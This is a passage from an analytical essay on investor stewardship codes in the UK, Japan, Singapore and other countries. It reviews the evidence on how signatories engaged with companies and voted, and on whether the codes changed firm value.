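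The companies that investors engage with seem to have been less impressed. Schroders describes a 2022 survey of the chairs of FTSE 100 companies, the hundred largest on the London market, in which the consensus was that engagement was "no longer working". The chairs accused asset managers of a box-ticking approach to stewardship and voting. Chairs have their own reasons to dislike shareholders who vote against them, and Schroders, as an asset manager, has its own view of how stewardship should work. Still, the contrast with the other survey is striking, because no manager in it thought engagement had got worse.

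Cheffins and Reddy conclude that the 2020 code probably brought no meaningful improvement in shareholder engagement, but they call the evidence "fragmentary". Their case is a legal and economic argument about what a voluntary code can do, and it doesn't measure the 2020 code's effects. It depends mainly on the code's history and on the weak incentives that both had described earlier. Reddy had published a similar prediction in March 2021, before the FRC had assessed any reports.

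The managers could be right that they were doing more, and Reddy could also be right that few of them were doing what Walker had asked for, because the two sides may be describing different kinds of engagement. Reddy had expected managers to engage on cheap, portfolio-wide issues rather than on one company's problems, and Tilba and colleagues' interviews fit this quite well. Their interviewees talked mostly about climate, diversity and company governance, and about letters sent to many companies as part of a campaign. About nine in ten of the managers surveyed had written letters to put pressure on a company, but only about one in twenty had called a shareholder meeting.

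Reddy suggested asking for reports on what investors do when an activist hedge fund starts a campaign. Activists rarely hold enough shares to win a vote alone, so the large institutions decide the result, and those institutions' clients have an interest in knowing how they decided. The FRC did not base the 2020 code on this suggestion, although Reddy thought the code's new attention to market-wide risks was a step towards the kinds of engagement that actually happen.

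A better test of the code would compare what later happened at companies owned by managers that narrowly passed in 2021 and at those owned by managers that narrowly failed. Outside researchers would struggle to make this comparison because the FRC did not publish the names of the managers that failed.

### Six principles instead of twelve

The FRC (2025) published a shorter code in June 2025 that took effect in January 2026. Asset owners and managers now have six principles. The FRC merged the principles on engagement, collaboration and escalation into one and kept a separate one for voting and other rights. An investor that hires outside managers and never deals with companies itself can skip both principles and instead report on how it chooses and oversees those managers.

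The FRC justified the merger on the grounds that collaboration and escalation are tools, not ends in themselves. Its *Feedback statement* (2025) adds that a signatory will not need to use them every year. This is a fair point, because a manager with a whole section on escalation to fill has a reason to find something to escalate. Some investors who responded to the FRC's consultation worried instead that managers would take the merger as a sign that these tools mattered less.

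Signatories now report in two parts. They submit an Activities and Outcomes Report every year and a Policy and Context Disclosure every four years. The disclosure covers matters such as governance, staffing and policies. The FRC first proposed requiring both every year, even if the policies had not changed, but respondents said that somebody would still have to check and sign off an unchanged document.

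The FRC also replaced the detailed "reporting expectations" under each principle with short prompts and optional guidance. Cheffins and Reddy write that the FRC "substantially downgraded" the reporting of outcomes, while the FRC says that the new code sharpens the focus on activities and outcomes. Both descriptions are defensible. Applicants must still cover outcomes, which should take up more of each report now that policies aren't repeated every year. But the code specifies in less detail what signatories must say about outcomes, which gives managers more room to be vague.

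The definition of stewardship also became narrower. In the 2020 version, stewardship created value for clients "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". Some readers had taken this to mean that every signatory must show it had delivered such benefits. In the 2026 version, investors create long-term sustainable value for clients and "have regard to" the economy, the environment and society while doing so.

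Existing signatories had a year's grace. As long as they sent in a report in 2026, they stayed on the list whatever the report was like. Some respondents had asked for an arrangement of this kind because losing signatory status could cost them business. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet* says that it will contact signatories whose reports would fail in a normal year and explain its concerns, and that new applicants must still pass an assessment. (AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks too, but each company decides for itself what to take out.)

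### Less paperwork or a lower bar

There were good reasons to cut the code. Five of the smaller managers that Tilba and colleagues interviewed, along with some asset owners, felt overwhelmed by reporting and feared that they would spend more time documenting engagement than doing it. Larger firms coped much better. Small managers in the study had an average of four people who spent at least half their time on stewardship, while large ones had 22, yet both had to address the same twelve principles. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, people also complained that the 2020 code led investors to ask companies for a lot of information that sometimes did nothing for engagement.

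On this view, the 2026 code removes work that benefited nobody. ShareSoc, which represents individual shareholders, welcomes the overhaul in its *2026 FRC Stewardship Code* and hopes it will move attention from boilerplate policies to action. Its support carries some weight because individual shareholders do not write stewardship reports and gain nothing directly from shorter ones.

But most of the pressure for change came from people who do write the reports, or from their representatives. Asset managers sent 35% of the 182 written responses to the consultation, asset owners 21%, membership bodies 18% and service providers 10%. These groups wanted more than lighter reporting, and some respondents warned the FRC not to lose the high standard of disclosure that had given the code its international reputation. They had a commercial interest in that reputation, since a place on the list of signatories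 is worth less if anyone can get one.

Cheffins and Reddy put much of the change down to politics. In their account, the 2020 code came when the government wanted business to take more responsibility for its effects on society. Theresa May's Conservatives lost their majority in the 2017 election and with it much of their ability to pass laws, so the government relied on the FRC to deliver this agenda through its codes. A few years later the priority was growth. The Financial Conduct Authority began to relax its rules for listed companies in 2021 because of fears that heavy regulation was discouraging companies from joining the London market. In 2023 the government made the FRC's role in promoting growth and competitiveness explicit in its remit, and the FRC's chief executive responded that the coming review of the code would pursue stewardship "in a proportionate way". The FRC presented the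 2026 code as supporting economic growth and investment.

This explains the timing better than the evidence on engagement does. By 2024, the evidence showed that the 2020 code was expensive and that its benefits were hard to see, but not that it had failed. A government that wanted more regulation might have responded to the same facts by asking for grades or outside checks on the reports.

Cheffins and Reddy see the 2026 code as the "end of the road" for trying to produce shareholder engagement through a stewardship code. The FRC's short codes of 2010 and 2012 did not work, its long and demanding code of 2020 apparently did not either, and it has now gone back to a short one. If a future regulator makes the code longer again, they argue, it cannot credibly claim that this will get investors more involved in companies, because the UK has already tried it.

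This seems right as a forecast about the 2026 code. The new code asks for less than its predecessor did, and it does nothing about the cost of engagement or who gains from it. Their point that only two of the six new principles relate directly to shareholder activism is weaker than it looks, because by a similar count, four of the previous twelve did, which is the same proportion.

The claim that the UK has tried everything is also too strong. Kingman had recommended roughly that the FRC publish grades based on evidence of activities and outcomes, but it never did. Such grades would have let clients tell a good steward from an adequate one. Cheffins and Reddy could reply that, even with grades, a manager would still be spending £100,000 to earn £1,000. They might well be right, unless enough clients chose their managers by grade.

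### The first reports under the new code

The FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026) reports that the spring 2026 round produced 191 signatories to the new code, including six new asset managers. The FRC describes all 191 as meeting the conditions for signatories, but for existing signatories the main condition in 2026 was to submit a report on time, so the figure does not show how many would have passed a normal assessment. Another 99 organisations were still listed because of their last successful application under the 2020 code, bringing the total to 290.

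That is one fewer than in January. Six managers had joined, so about seven organisations must have left or merged with others. There was no surge in departures or in sign-ups to the easier code. The autumn window closed on 31 October, and the FRC has usually published autumn results between January and March.

The FRC had expected signatories to shorten their reports by 20–30%. In its first review, published in November, the FRC (2026) found that about 70% of reports were shorter than the year before and that the average reduction was 20%. Reports may shrink further in 2027, because signatories had to include the policy section this time and most will not need to submit it again for four years. About a quarter of signatories chose to submit the two parts as separate documents.

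The FRC thought reporting on engagement remained strong, with useful case studies of what signatories had contributed and what resulted. It was less satisfied with how signatories described their oversight of outside managers and service providers. It had found a similar weakness in 2021 in the reports of the applicants it refused. If pension funds can't say much about how they check on their managers, many of them may not be checking very closely.

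From 2027 the FRC can again remove existing signatories whose reports fall short. It will then have to decide how much evidence it can demand from firms it has just encouraged to write shorter reports.

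## Japan's Stewardship Code and how signatories voted

Japan published its stewardship code in February 2014. Its drafters translated the seven principles of the British code and considered what to change in each, so the two documents look similar. Goto argues that their purposes were nearly opposite. In Britain, Walker thought that shareholders had let banks take too much risk. The Japanese government thought that companies were too cautious and not profitable enough, and it wanted shareholders to put more pressure on managers.

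Japanese managers had long been protected from shareholder pressure. Banks and business partners often owned more than half of a large company's shares, and they backed its managers to keep its business. Domestic institutional investors had similar ties. For example, a life insurer might own 3% of a car-parts maker and also run the company's pension scheme. If the insurer voted against reappointing the president, its policyholders might eventually gain a little from better management, but the insurer might lose the pension contract the next year. Foreign investors had fewer such ties, and in Goto's account the code was meant to make domestic institutions act more like them.

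The idea of copying the British code came from Takeshi Niinami, who ran the Lawson chain of convenience stores and sat on a government council on competitiveness. In March 2013 Niinami told the council that companies needed discipline from "outspoken shareholders". He said Japanese companies claimed to manage for the long term, but their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) had not risen even over the long term. The economy minister, Akira Amari, disagreed. He feared that investors who had just bought shares would take profits that a company had built up over years and needed for research.

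The code's wording reflects this disagreement. It drops the British principles on stepping up pressure and acting with other investors, and instead asks investors to reach a common understanding with companies and work with them to solve problems. The English translation says investors should "monitor" companies, whereas the Japanese original says only that they should properly grasp their circumstances. Goto sees the gentle language as a concession to Amari's side but thinks Niinami's side won, mainly because the government's other reforms in those years also strengthened shareholders. Goto is inferring motives, but later revisions of the code fit this interpretation quite well.

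It also makes the Japanese code easier to test than the British one. Niinami wanted domestic institutions to stop protecting the managers of unprofitable companies, which should be visible in their votes, whereas Walker wanted good judgement about when to intervene, which is hard to measure.

### Who signed

The Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, keeps the list of signatories. The list had 127 names by the end of May 2014 (Mondo Visione, a financial news site, 2014), 214 by December 2016 (Tsukioka, *The Impact of Japan's Stewardship Code on Shareholder Voting*), and 350 by the end of 2025 (Mondo Visione, *Japan Financial Services Agency*, 2026).

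Getting on the list of signatories is easy. An investor states on its website that it accepts the code, adds the policies the code calls for, explains any departures, and tells the FSA where to find these disclosures. The FSA does not assess their quality before listing the investor, whereas Britain's FRC has done so since 2020. It also keeps on the list every institution that has accepted any version of the code since 2014. Signatories had until the end of 2025 to update their disclosures for that year's revision, but by then only 282 of the 350 had accepted the new version. The Financial Services Agency's *Stewardship Code* (2026) lists 354 signatories as of June 2026, of which 295 had accepted it. Some of the others may have merged or closed, but the total clearly overstates how many investors are keeping up with the code.

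Nearly all signatories also said they complied. Goto cites FSA data from December 2016 showing compliance rates above 90% for each of the seven principles. Because signatories had so few departures to explain, their reports were of little help to clients choosing between managers.

Many of the clients had not signed either. In April 2018 Japan had 774 private pension funds, and apart from the funds of financial companies and a few associations, only three had signed. Goto writes that few signed because most of the funds were too small to hire stewardship staff, their members had little ability to pressure them, and the FSA did not supervise them. The position has improved since, at least on paper. The June 2026 list has 89 pension funds, one of which is a joint entry for a group with 285 member funds.

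### Votes against the managers of weak companies

Since 2010, Japanese listed companies have had to publish the number of votes for and against each proposal. Tsukioka used these totals to test whether the code had changed how signatories voted. The study covers 3,601 non-financial companies from 2010 to 2016, with 15,091 observations, each for one company in one year. It looks at votes on appointing chief executives and other "representative directors", who have authority to act for the company.

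The totals don't show who cast the votes, and investors did not publish their own voting records before the code, so Tsukioka had to infer how signatories voted from how much of each company they owned. Suppose two companies are equally unprofitable, and signatory trust banks, which combine ordinary banking with holding and investing other people's assets, own 1% of the first and 3% of the second. If the second company's president gets fewer votes against, the trust banks were probably supporting the president. If the pattern reverses after February 2014, they have probably started voting against. Tsukioka makes this comparison statistically, allowing for differences in size, debt, industry and the share of outside directors, and counts a company as weak if its return on equity is below the median for its industry.

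The code's effect on trust banks depended on whether they lent money to the company. The table shows sums of the study's estimates for weak companies. Each figure is the change in the percentage of votes against the chief executive associated with that group holding one more percentage point of the company's shares.

| Signatory shareholder | Before the code | After the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trust banks that did not lend to the company | −0.43 | +0.19 |
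| Trust banks that lent to the company | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Insurers that did not lend to the company | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Insurers that lent to the company | −0.02 | +0.11 |

At companies they had not lent to, trust banks went from shielding weak chief executives to opposing them. The swing of about 0.6 points is large, since one percentage point of shares can add only a little over one point to the vote against, even if every share changes sides. Trust banks barely changed how they voted at companies they had lent to. The same trust bank can appear in both rows, because the rows depend on whether it lends to that particular company. Each signatory had accepted the same code and published a single policy, but they seem to have acted on it mainly where doing so did not put a loan at risk.

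The results for insurers are less certain. In the manuscript, signatory insurers became more likely to oppose weak managers whether or not they lent to the company, and Tsukioka suggests that lending mattered less to their business. But the abstract of the published version, Tsukioka (2020), reports the change only for trust banks and insurers that did not lend. The manuscript's estimate for lending insurers was borderline for representative directors as a whole, so it is safer not to rely on it. For insurers that did not lend, the table suggests that the change came more from no longer defending weak chief executives than from starting to oppose them.

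Neither group could have removed many managers. Signatory trust banks that had not lent to a company held only about 0.2% of its shares on average, so the change in their voting added roughly 0.13 percentage points to the vote against the chief executive. Signatory insurers held more, about 2.3%, but changed their voting less, and added perhaps 0.2 points. The average vote against a chief executive rose from 2.8% to 3.3%, and companies almost never lost one of these votes. The study may understate the trust banks' influence because its ownership figures leave out shares in trust accounts, which probably include many of the shares that trust banks vote on behalf of pension clients.

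A bigger problem is that other things changed at the same time. In 2014 Parliament amended company law to press companies to appoint an outside director, and in 2015 a new governance code asked for two independent ones. The proxy adviser ISS was also recommending votes against top managers at companies whose return on equity had averaged under 5% for five years and was not improving. Even where signatory trust banks owned no shares, opposition to the chief executives of weak companies rose by about 0.8 points after the code, relative to stronger companies, so other shareholders must have been voting against them.

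The result for pension funds supports the same conclusion. After the code, each extra percentage point held by pension funds was associated with almost two extra percentage points of votes against a weak company's chief executive. The pension funds could not have cast that many votes themselves unless only about half of all shares were voted. They probably tended to own companies where other shareholders were dissatisfied too. Tsukioka also couldn't tell from the ownership data which pension funds had signed the code.

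Ideally, the study would have compared signatories with similar investors that had not signed, but nearly all the large trust banks and insurers had signed. The trust banks that did not sign owned 0.04% of the average company. Ordinary banks and business partners, which the code did not cover, kept supporting weak managers throughout. That fits the idea that the code made a difference, but those shareholders also had the most business to lose by opposing managers.

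The study is fairly good evidence that trust banks changed how they voted, but weaker evidence that the code caused the change. The contrast between borrowers and non-borrowers is the most convincing part, because a general trend toward voting against managers would presumably have affected votes at borrowers too, unless something held the lenders back.

### Publishing each vote

Under the first Japanese code, signatories published their votes only as totals for each kind of proposal. Mitsubishi UFJ Trust, for example, has published these totals since 2014. Under the May 2017 revision, signatories had to publish how they voted on every item at every company or explain why they did not. The 2014 code left this out because companies and some investors objected. In 2017 the objectors argued that investors would start to vote by formula and have less useful conversations with companies. The FSA's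 expert council went ahead anyway to expose conflicts of interest inside large financial groups.

Vote totals can hide favoritism. Suppose a trust bank has a policy of opposing presidents whose companies have had very low returns for five years. It votes at 1,000 companies, of which 100 fail this test, and 30 of those 100 borrow from the trust bank's parent. The trust bank opposes the other 70 presidents and supports all 30 borrowers' presidents. It then reports that it voted against 7% of presidents in line with its policy, and nobody outside can tell that it made an exception for its parent's customers. If it publishes each vote, a client or journalist can find the low-return companies whose presidents it supported.

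A firm can improve a policy statement by redrafting it, as in the British tiering exercise, but it can improve a published voting record only by voting differently. Publication may even help the trust bank's own staff. When a borrower's president complains, they can reply that the policy is public and that everyone would have noticed an exception. (An AI company that publishes its test results for each model, next to the threshold it set beforehand, gives outsiders something similar to check.)

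There were early signs that disclosure mattered. According to Goto, Mitsubishi UFJ Trust revealed that it had voted against re-electing directors of Mitsubishi Motors in December 2016, although both companies belong to the Mitsubishi group, which is known for its unity. This was a few months before the revision, but just after an FSA council had proposed publishing individual votes. In June 2017 Mizuho Trust Bank supported a shareholder proposal that its own parent company's management opposed. But average support for management proposals at Nikkei 225 companies, excluding takeover defences, fell by less than one percentage point at that June's meetings, according to figures Goto cites.

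Waseda University's *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability* (2025) describes a more systematic test by Daisuke Uchida and Toru Yoshikawa. They analysed 7,887 proposals to elect directors, covering 5,051 people at 495 of Japan's 500 largest listed companies. Votes against directors rose significantly after the 2017 revision. The rise was larger at companies where domestic institutions owned more of the shares, and there was little or no change where foreign institutions owned more. It was also largest for directors who seemed to have performed badly or to lack the right qualifications. This suggests that investors were not merely trying to look tough, since they could have done that by opposing directors more or less at random.

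Uchida and Yoshikawa attribute the difference between domestic and foreign investors to their dependence on the regulator. A Japanese trust bank or insurer needs to look legitimate to Japanese regulators, whereas a large American manager looks more to international standards. Two simpler explanations are that foreign institutions were already voting against weak managers before 2014, so they had less to change, and that some of them ignored the request to publish their votes. A lawyer quoted by asialaw, a legal publication, said that many large Japanese institutions had begun to publish their votes or announced that they would, while some overseas investors still opposed the rule and were taking no steps to comply. But in April 2018 two of the four largest Japanese life insurers had not decided to publish. One of them, Nippon Life, had instead set up an outside advisory council to oversee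 its voting.

As in Tsukioka's study, the evidence comes from comparing ownership with voting totals. The 2017 revision included other measures, such as asking managers to set up independent committees for conflicts of interest, so the effect of publishing votes is hard to isolate. *Every Vote Counts* (Li and Yoon, 2023) found a similar pattern across several countries. After regulators made asset managers disclose their votes, more shareholders voted and management proposals met more opposition, especially when proxy advisers had recommended voting against them. The study is a preliminary draft, but it makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the Japanese result.

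The objection about voting by formula remains serious, because an investor can most easily defend a published vote by pointing to a rule. The Japanese code itself warns against treating a voting policy as a mechanical checklist. Publishing votes also doesn't show what an investor said to a company in private. It fixes the fairly narrow problem of investors quietly avoiding votes against their own customers, which was much of what worried the Japanese government.

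### A client that pays for engagement

The Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) invests the reserves of Japan's public pensions. *Universal Owner and Impact of Its Engagement Program* (Shibata and Suzuki, 2026) puts its assets at ¥258 trillion, or $1.6 trillion, at the end of 2024. GPIF owned about 6.4% of the Japanese stock market, nearly all of it through index funds run by outside managers, so losing GPIF as a client would cost a manager a great deal of money.

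GPIF accepted the stewardship code in 2014, as Sustainable Investor notes, and Eco-Business' *Japan pension fund GPIF urges stronger stewardship to boost long-term returns* reports that the fund requires its outside managers to adopt stewardship principles. Since the 2017 financial year, its equity managers have also had to submit records of their engagements, with the date, the subject and whom they met. In 2016 the fund began surveying listed companies, partly about their dealings with these managers, which gives the companies a chance to contradict a manager that overstates its engagement.

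In 2017 GPIF also gave stewardship much more weight when it assessed its index managers, whom clients normally judge on cost and accurate tracking. It chose Asset Management One and Fidelity as the first managers of what it calls engagement-enhanced passive funds, and added two more managers in 2021. Each sets engagement goals for several years, with annual milestones, and receives a different fee from an ordinary index manager to pay for this work.

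This addresses part of the free-rider problem, because the manager no longer has to pay for the work. Other shareholders still receive almost 94% of any gain, but GPIF owns so much that paying for engagement can still be worthwhile. Shibata and Suzuki calculate that if engagement raised the whole market by 1%, GPIF would gain more than ¥600 billion, or about $4 billion. Few other clients own enough to benefit so much from paying for engagement.

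Shibata and Suzuki analysed the managers' records from April 2017 to December 2022, which cover 26,792 engagements by 21 funds. Annual engagements doubled from 3,128 in the 2017 financial year to 6,274 in 2021. Some of this increase may be due to better record-keeping, since GPIF had just begun to judge managers partly on their stewardship. The most common subjects were board structure, business strategy and climate change. Managers mostly talked to large companies, especially ones that already published a lot about themselves.

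The researchers took the thousand largest companies and matched those that managers had engaged on a subject with similar companies that they had not. They then compared how the two groups changed after the first engagement. Companies engaged about their boards ended up with 0.15 more independent directors on average, and their market value rose by about 6% relative to the others. Engagement about companies' shareholdings in business partners led to slightly smaller holdings. After engagement on climate change, the proportion of companies with a target for cutting emissions rose by 8 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

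The effect on climate performance was also limited. Emissions from the electricity and heat that companies bought fell relative to the size of their business, but emissions from their own factories and vehicles did not clearly fall. Shibata and Suzuki suggest that companies can switch to a greener electricity supplier fairly quickly, but may have to change how they make things to cut their own emissions. Across the whole sample, engagement on business strategy and financial strategy led to no clear improvement on the measures the researchers could test, and no subject of engagement clearly raised return on equity, although low returns had been Niinami's main complaint in 2013.

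The study reports 334 estimates. At the significance threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about 17 apparent improvements and 17 apparent deteriorations. They found 56 improvements and one deterioration. The estimates overlap, so this is a rough check, but chance is not a good explanation for such a lopsided result.

Selection is a better reason for doubt, because managers chose which companies to talk to and may have chosen ones that were already willing to change. The researchers matched companies on size, profitability, debt and similar measures, but couldn't match them on willingness. Managers had also engaged almost all of the hundred largest companies, so the comparison companies for these were considerably smaller, and the researchers advise caution about that group.

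GPIF also influenced companies during the same years by putting extra money into those with high scores for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. This investment grew from about ¥1.2 trillion in 2017 to ¥3.9 trillion by the end of the 2021 financial year. The trading company Itochu called its exclusion from GPIF's chosen ESG indices in 2017 an important management issue, and worked for three years to get in. Companies like Itochu might have improved more because of the prospect of new investment than because of anything a fund manager said in a meeting.

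Two people who had worked on the programme at GPIF supplied the records and advised the researchers throughout. GPIF's conflict-of-interest rules kept them from being listed as co-authors. Outsiders could not have obtained this data any other way, but this arrangement means the fund's own staff helped evaluate its programme.

The study also doesn't separate paid engagement from ordinary engagement, so it can't show whether the extra fees were worth it. *Does Paying Passive Managers to Engage Improve ESG Performance?* (Becht, Franks and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It examines the paid mandate that GPIF gave its largest index manager in 2018 and finds that the manager's engagement improved companies' ESG scores. These scores depend partly on what companies disclose, so they are easier to raise than profits. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a large client can get managers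 to engage more and that companies respond. Companies seem to have responded most clearly on things a board can change without altering the main business.

### The 2025 revision and acting together

The Financial Services Agency (FSA) revised the code again in 2020 and in June 2025. According to its *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025), the latest revision mainly aimed to encourage investors to engage with companies jointly and to let companies find out who their shareholders are. A company often sees only a custodian's name on its share register. Under the revised code, investors should tell a company how many of its shares they hold when the company asks, and should publish their policy on such requests.

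The FSA also shortened the code for the first time, cutting or merging passages that it thought investors had absorbed. It warned that more detailed requirements might lead investors to satisfy the form of the code and forget its purpose. The FRC made a similar argument in Britain that month. But the FSA kept "comply or explain", which the FRC had dropped in 2020.

In the consultation, companies and investors each worried that the other side would not use the new provisions as intended. Some respondents warned investors not to join group initiatives just to tick a box, or to use their combined shareholdings to bully a company. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) promised to follow how the dialogue developed, and repeated the promise in July 2026 after a revision of the separate code for company boards. The FSA's *Message to Institutional Investors Who Have Accepted the Stewardship Code* (2026)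 tells investors not to put pressure on a company merely by quoting that code, without considering the company's circumstances. Evidently investors, like companies, can treat "comply or explain" as a checklist.

Joint engagement also had a legal problem. An investor that owns more than 5% of a Japanese listed company must report its holding publicly, and investors that count as "joint holders" must add their shares together. Suppose four managers each own 2% of a company and agree to press it for a new chair. If the law treats them as joint holders, they must report their combined 8%, though none of them had to report alone. A manager that attended a few joint meetings without realising this could break the law. Managers also worried about "acts of material proposal", a legal term for proposing major changes at a company, because an institution that made one could lose its right to lighter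 reporting rules.

The FSA had tried to settle this in February 2014, when it published a clarification of the law alongside the original code. It does not seem to have reassured people. The 2017 revision told investors that joint engagement could be beneficial, but a Japanese lawyer told asialaw that some had believed it was illegal, and that Japanese investors had almost no experience of it. Jamie Allen of the Asian Corporate Governance Association said that investors who worked together still risked prosecution. He described a grey area in which they could ask a company questions but could not make suggestions. He wanted an explicit exemption, like those in Britain and Australia. (AI companies that want to coordinate on safety have a similar worry about antitrust law.)

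Going further required a change in the law, so in 2024 Parliament amended the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act to clarify who counts as a joint holder and what counts as an act of material proposal. Mondo Visione's *Laws, Regulations, And Q&As* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the FSA set out what this meant for engagement. On 1 May 2026 the new rules replaced the 2014 clarification, the FSA's first attempt to reassure investors. Many Japanese companies hold their annual meetings in late June, so investors have had only one main season to use the new rules.

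## Stewardship codes in other countries

Japan was one of many countries that adapted the British code. Katelouzou and Siems, in *The Global Diffusion of Stewardship Codes*, collected 41 codes and similar documents from 1991 to 2019. Eight countries published one between 2010 and 2015, and eleven more followed in 2016 and 2017. Nearly all the new documents in 2018 and 2019 came from countries that already had one. At least 19 jurisdictions now have a code, according to the OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship*. In one comparison, private bodies such as investors' associations wrote the code in nearly half of the jurisdictions. The EU passed a directive on shareholder rights instead of a code.

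Drafters often borrowed British wording. Katelouzou and Siems used plagiarism-detection software to find matching strings of at least four words in the codes. Malaysia's 2014 code shares 501 words with the British code of 2012, including a passage that encourages signatories to review their policy statements every year and name a contact person.

Puchniak and Lim (2020), in *The False Hope of Stewardship in the Context of Controlling Shareholders*, found a counterpart to all seven British principles in about four out of five foreign codes. This overstates the similarity, because they counted a principle as present if something equivalent appeared anywhere in the document, even in the preamble. Katelouzou and Siems found that foreign codes were least likely to adopt the principles on stepping up pressure and on acting with other investors, which are probably the two that company managers like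 least.

Other countries also had their own reasons for wanting a code. Kenya's regulator published one in 2017 as part of an effort to attract investment and make the country a regional financial centre. Kenyan institutional investors had still not signed up when Katelouzou and Siems wrote.

### Singapore's principles

The British code assumes that institutional investors could control companies if they acted together. *Diversity of Shareholder Stewardship in Asia* (Goto, Koh and Puchniak, 2019) cites OECD samples of listed companies in which institutions of all kinds owned 63% of the shares by value in Britain but only 12% in Singapore. Most listed companies in Singapore have a controlling shareholder, usually a family or the state.

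A code that urges small shareholders to monitor managers does little to stop a controlling shareholder from running the company for its own benefit. Suppose a family owns 55% of a hotel company and institutions own 12%. The family needs no encouragement to watch the managers, since it probably chose them. But it could harm the other shareholders by, for instance, having the hotels buy laundry services from a cousin at twice the going rate. The institutions can study the company, meet the board and vote together, but the family can still outvote them on every ordinary resolution.

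Goto and colleagues, drawing on research by Puchniak and Samantha Tang, argue that Singapore adopted a stewardship code to show that it followed an international norm of good governance, without disturbing a system it thought was working. They call this "halo signaling".

Singapore's stewardship principles came out in November 2016. There are seven, as in Britain, with headings such as "Vote responsibly" and "Work together" (IMAS, *Singapore Stewardship Principles (SSP)*). The principles have no official signatories, so clients can't look up who has accepted them. Investors don't have to comply with the principles or explain why they haven't. They may follow "their own stewardship approach", which leaves no common standard to judge them by. A pension fund that wanted to move its money to a better steward would have very little information to help it choose.

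Stewardship Asia Centre's *Stewardship for Singapore Investors* (2016), which announced the launch of the principles, openly describes them as "wholly voluntary" and not intended to be a code. The centre is formally private, but Goto and colleagues point out that it is funded by Temasek, the state's investment company, which controls most of Singapore's largest listed companies. In effect, the country's most powerful controlling shareholder funded the guidance for other shareholders.

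In 2018 the centre published a second set of principles, for family businesses, which doesn't mention institutional investors. One principle is "Be mindful of succession", with advice on grooming heirs and bringing in outside experts. This doesn't seem like an attempt to loosen family control.

Goto and colleagues think it is reasonable, and not a sham, for Singapore to leave controlling shareholders alone. They believe the country's institutions already ensure that these shareholders normally behave well. That assumption is convenient, given that the same article describes self-interested controlling shareholders as the main governance problem in most of Asia.

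The official account also has some merit. MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, presents the principles as a complement to its rules, meant to encourage investors to use their rights and engage with companies. IMAS, the fund managers' trade body, lists members that support the principles, so clients can learn a little about who has accepted them. Stewardship Asia Centre describes the second edition, *Singapore Stewardship Principles for Responsible Investors 2.0* (2022), as putting more stress on outcomes, though it still consists of broad principles with suggested guidance. A government that sincerely wanted more active investors but preferred light regulation might have supported something similar, so the design is better evidence of what the principles can achieve than of why Singapore wanted them.

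Lim and Puchniak have a related worry that governments and controlling shareholders may use stewardship as a "smoke screen" on environmental and social issues. They think real change will probably require binding law.

### Thirteen adoptions and the value of companies

Shiraishi, Ikeda and colleagues (2019), in *Stewardship Code, Institutional Investors, and Firm Value*, found that stewardship codes made companies more valuable, at least where institutions owned a lot of the shares. We might not expect this if codes were only signals to outsiders. The data include 110,894 yearly observations of companies in 56 countries from 2005 to 2016. Thirteen of the countries introduced a code during that time.

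The researchers measured value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The sample average was 1.9.

Shiraishi and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average q of a country's companies rises from 1.5 to 1.8 after it adopts a code. Share prices may have been rising everywhere, so the whole 0.3 can't be credited to the code. If q rose from 1.5 to 1.7 over the same years at similar companies in a country without a code, the general rise accounts for 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is the estimated effect of the code. The method works only if q would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the code. Because a stewardship code is supposed to work through institutional investors, they also tested whether the extra rise was larger at companies where institutions owned more.

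After a country adopted a code, each additional percentage point of institutional ownership was associated with an extra 0.0023 in q, on top of the general link between institutional ownership and value that existed without any code. For a company whose institutional ownership is one standard deviation higher, or about 28 percentage points, the estimated total increase in q is about 0.15. More than half of that reflects the general link. The part tied to the code is about 0.07, or between 3% and 4% of the average q. A second set of estimates, designed to allow for investors choosing companies that were already valuable, puts the part tied to the code at about 0.13.

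The timing is also consistent with the codes having an effect. The link between ownership and value strengthened in the year after adoption but not in the year before. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each code had arrived five years earlier, they found no effect.

Most of the gain came from countries whose codes call for investors to set guidelines for stepping up pressure on a company, a principle that drafters elsewhere tended to drop. We would expect this if codes work by making investors more demanding, but the difference between the two groups of countries is only borderline significant.

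The evidence on how the companies became more valuable is weaker. Shiraishi and colleagues looked at industries with poor growth prospects, where shareholders usually want companies to pay out spare cash. They conclude that after a country adopted a code, companies with a larger share owned by institutions paid out more of their profits and held less cash, but only relative to companies with a smaller share. In the study's main estimates, companies' cash holdings in adopting countries rose relative to those of companies elsewhere, unless institutions owned nearly all of their shares.

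Several other things could have produced the rise in value. Governments often adopt a code alongside other reforms, as Japan did, and those reforms might also help companies with attentive shareholders the most. Tobin's q also depends on the share price, so it would rise if foreign funds bought more of the kinds of shares that institutions already favoured, even if nobody monitored the companies. The data don't show what type of institution owned the shares, where it was based, or whether it had signed a code.

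The result is probably less certain than it seems from the 110,894 observations, because they cover only 13 adoptions. Companies in the same country are affected by the same elections, currency swings and reforms, and the study's margins of error don't account for these shared influences, though they do account for repeated observations of the same company. Five of the 13 countries, including Singapore, adopted their codes in 2016, the last year of the data.

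### American investors and contested votes

Trang Nguyen and Charles Wang of Harvard Business School studied shareholder votes instead of prices. In nine jurisdictions that adopted codes between 2014 and 2017, they found no significant change in overall voting patterns, but shareholders in companies with few US institutional investors became more likely to oppose management in contested votes. They summarised their findings in *The Global Influence of Stewardship Codes on Shareholder Voting and Corporate Governance*, published in January 2025 on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

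Local investors do not seem to have been the main cause of the rise in votes against management. After a country adopted a code, US institutions invested in more of its companies and brought their voting practices with them, including a greater willingness to oppose management. Nguyen and Wang see this as support for the signalling account. They suggest that US investors took a code as a sign that a country was committed to international standards and might make its rules friendlier to shareholders. Their summary gives no figure for the rise, so it is hard to say whether it would have changed the result of many votes.

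It is also possible that other measures, not the code, attracted the Americans, since a country that wants foreign money is likely to try several at once.

### Effects without better stewards

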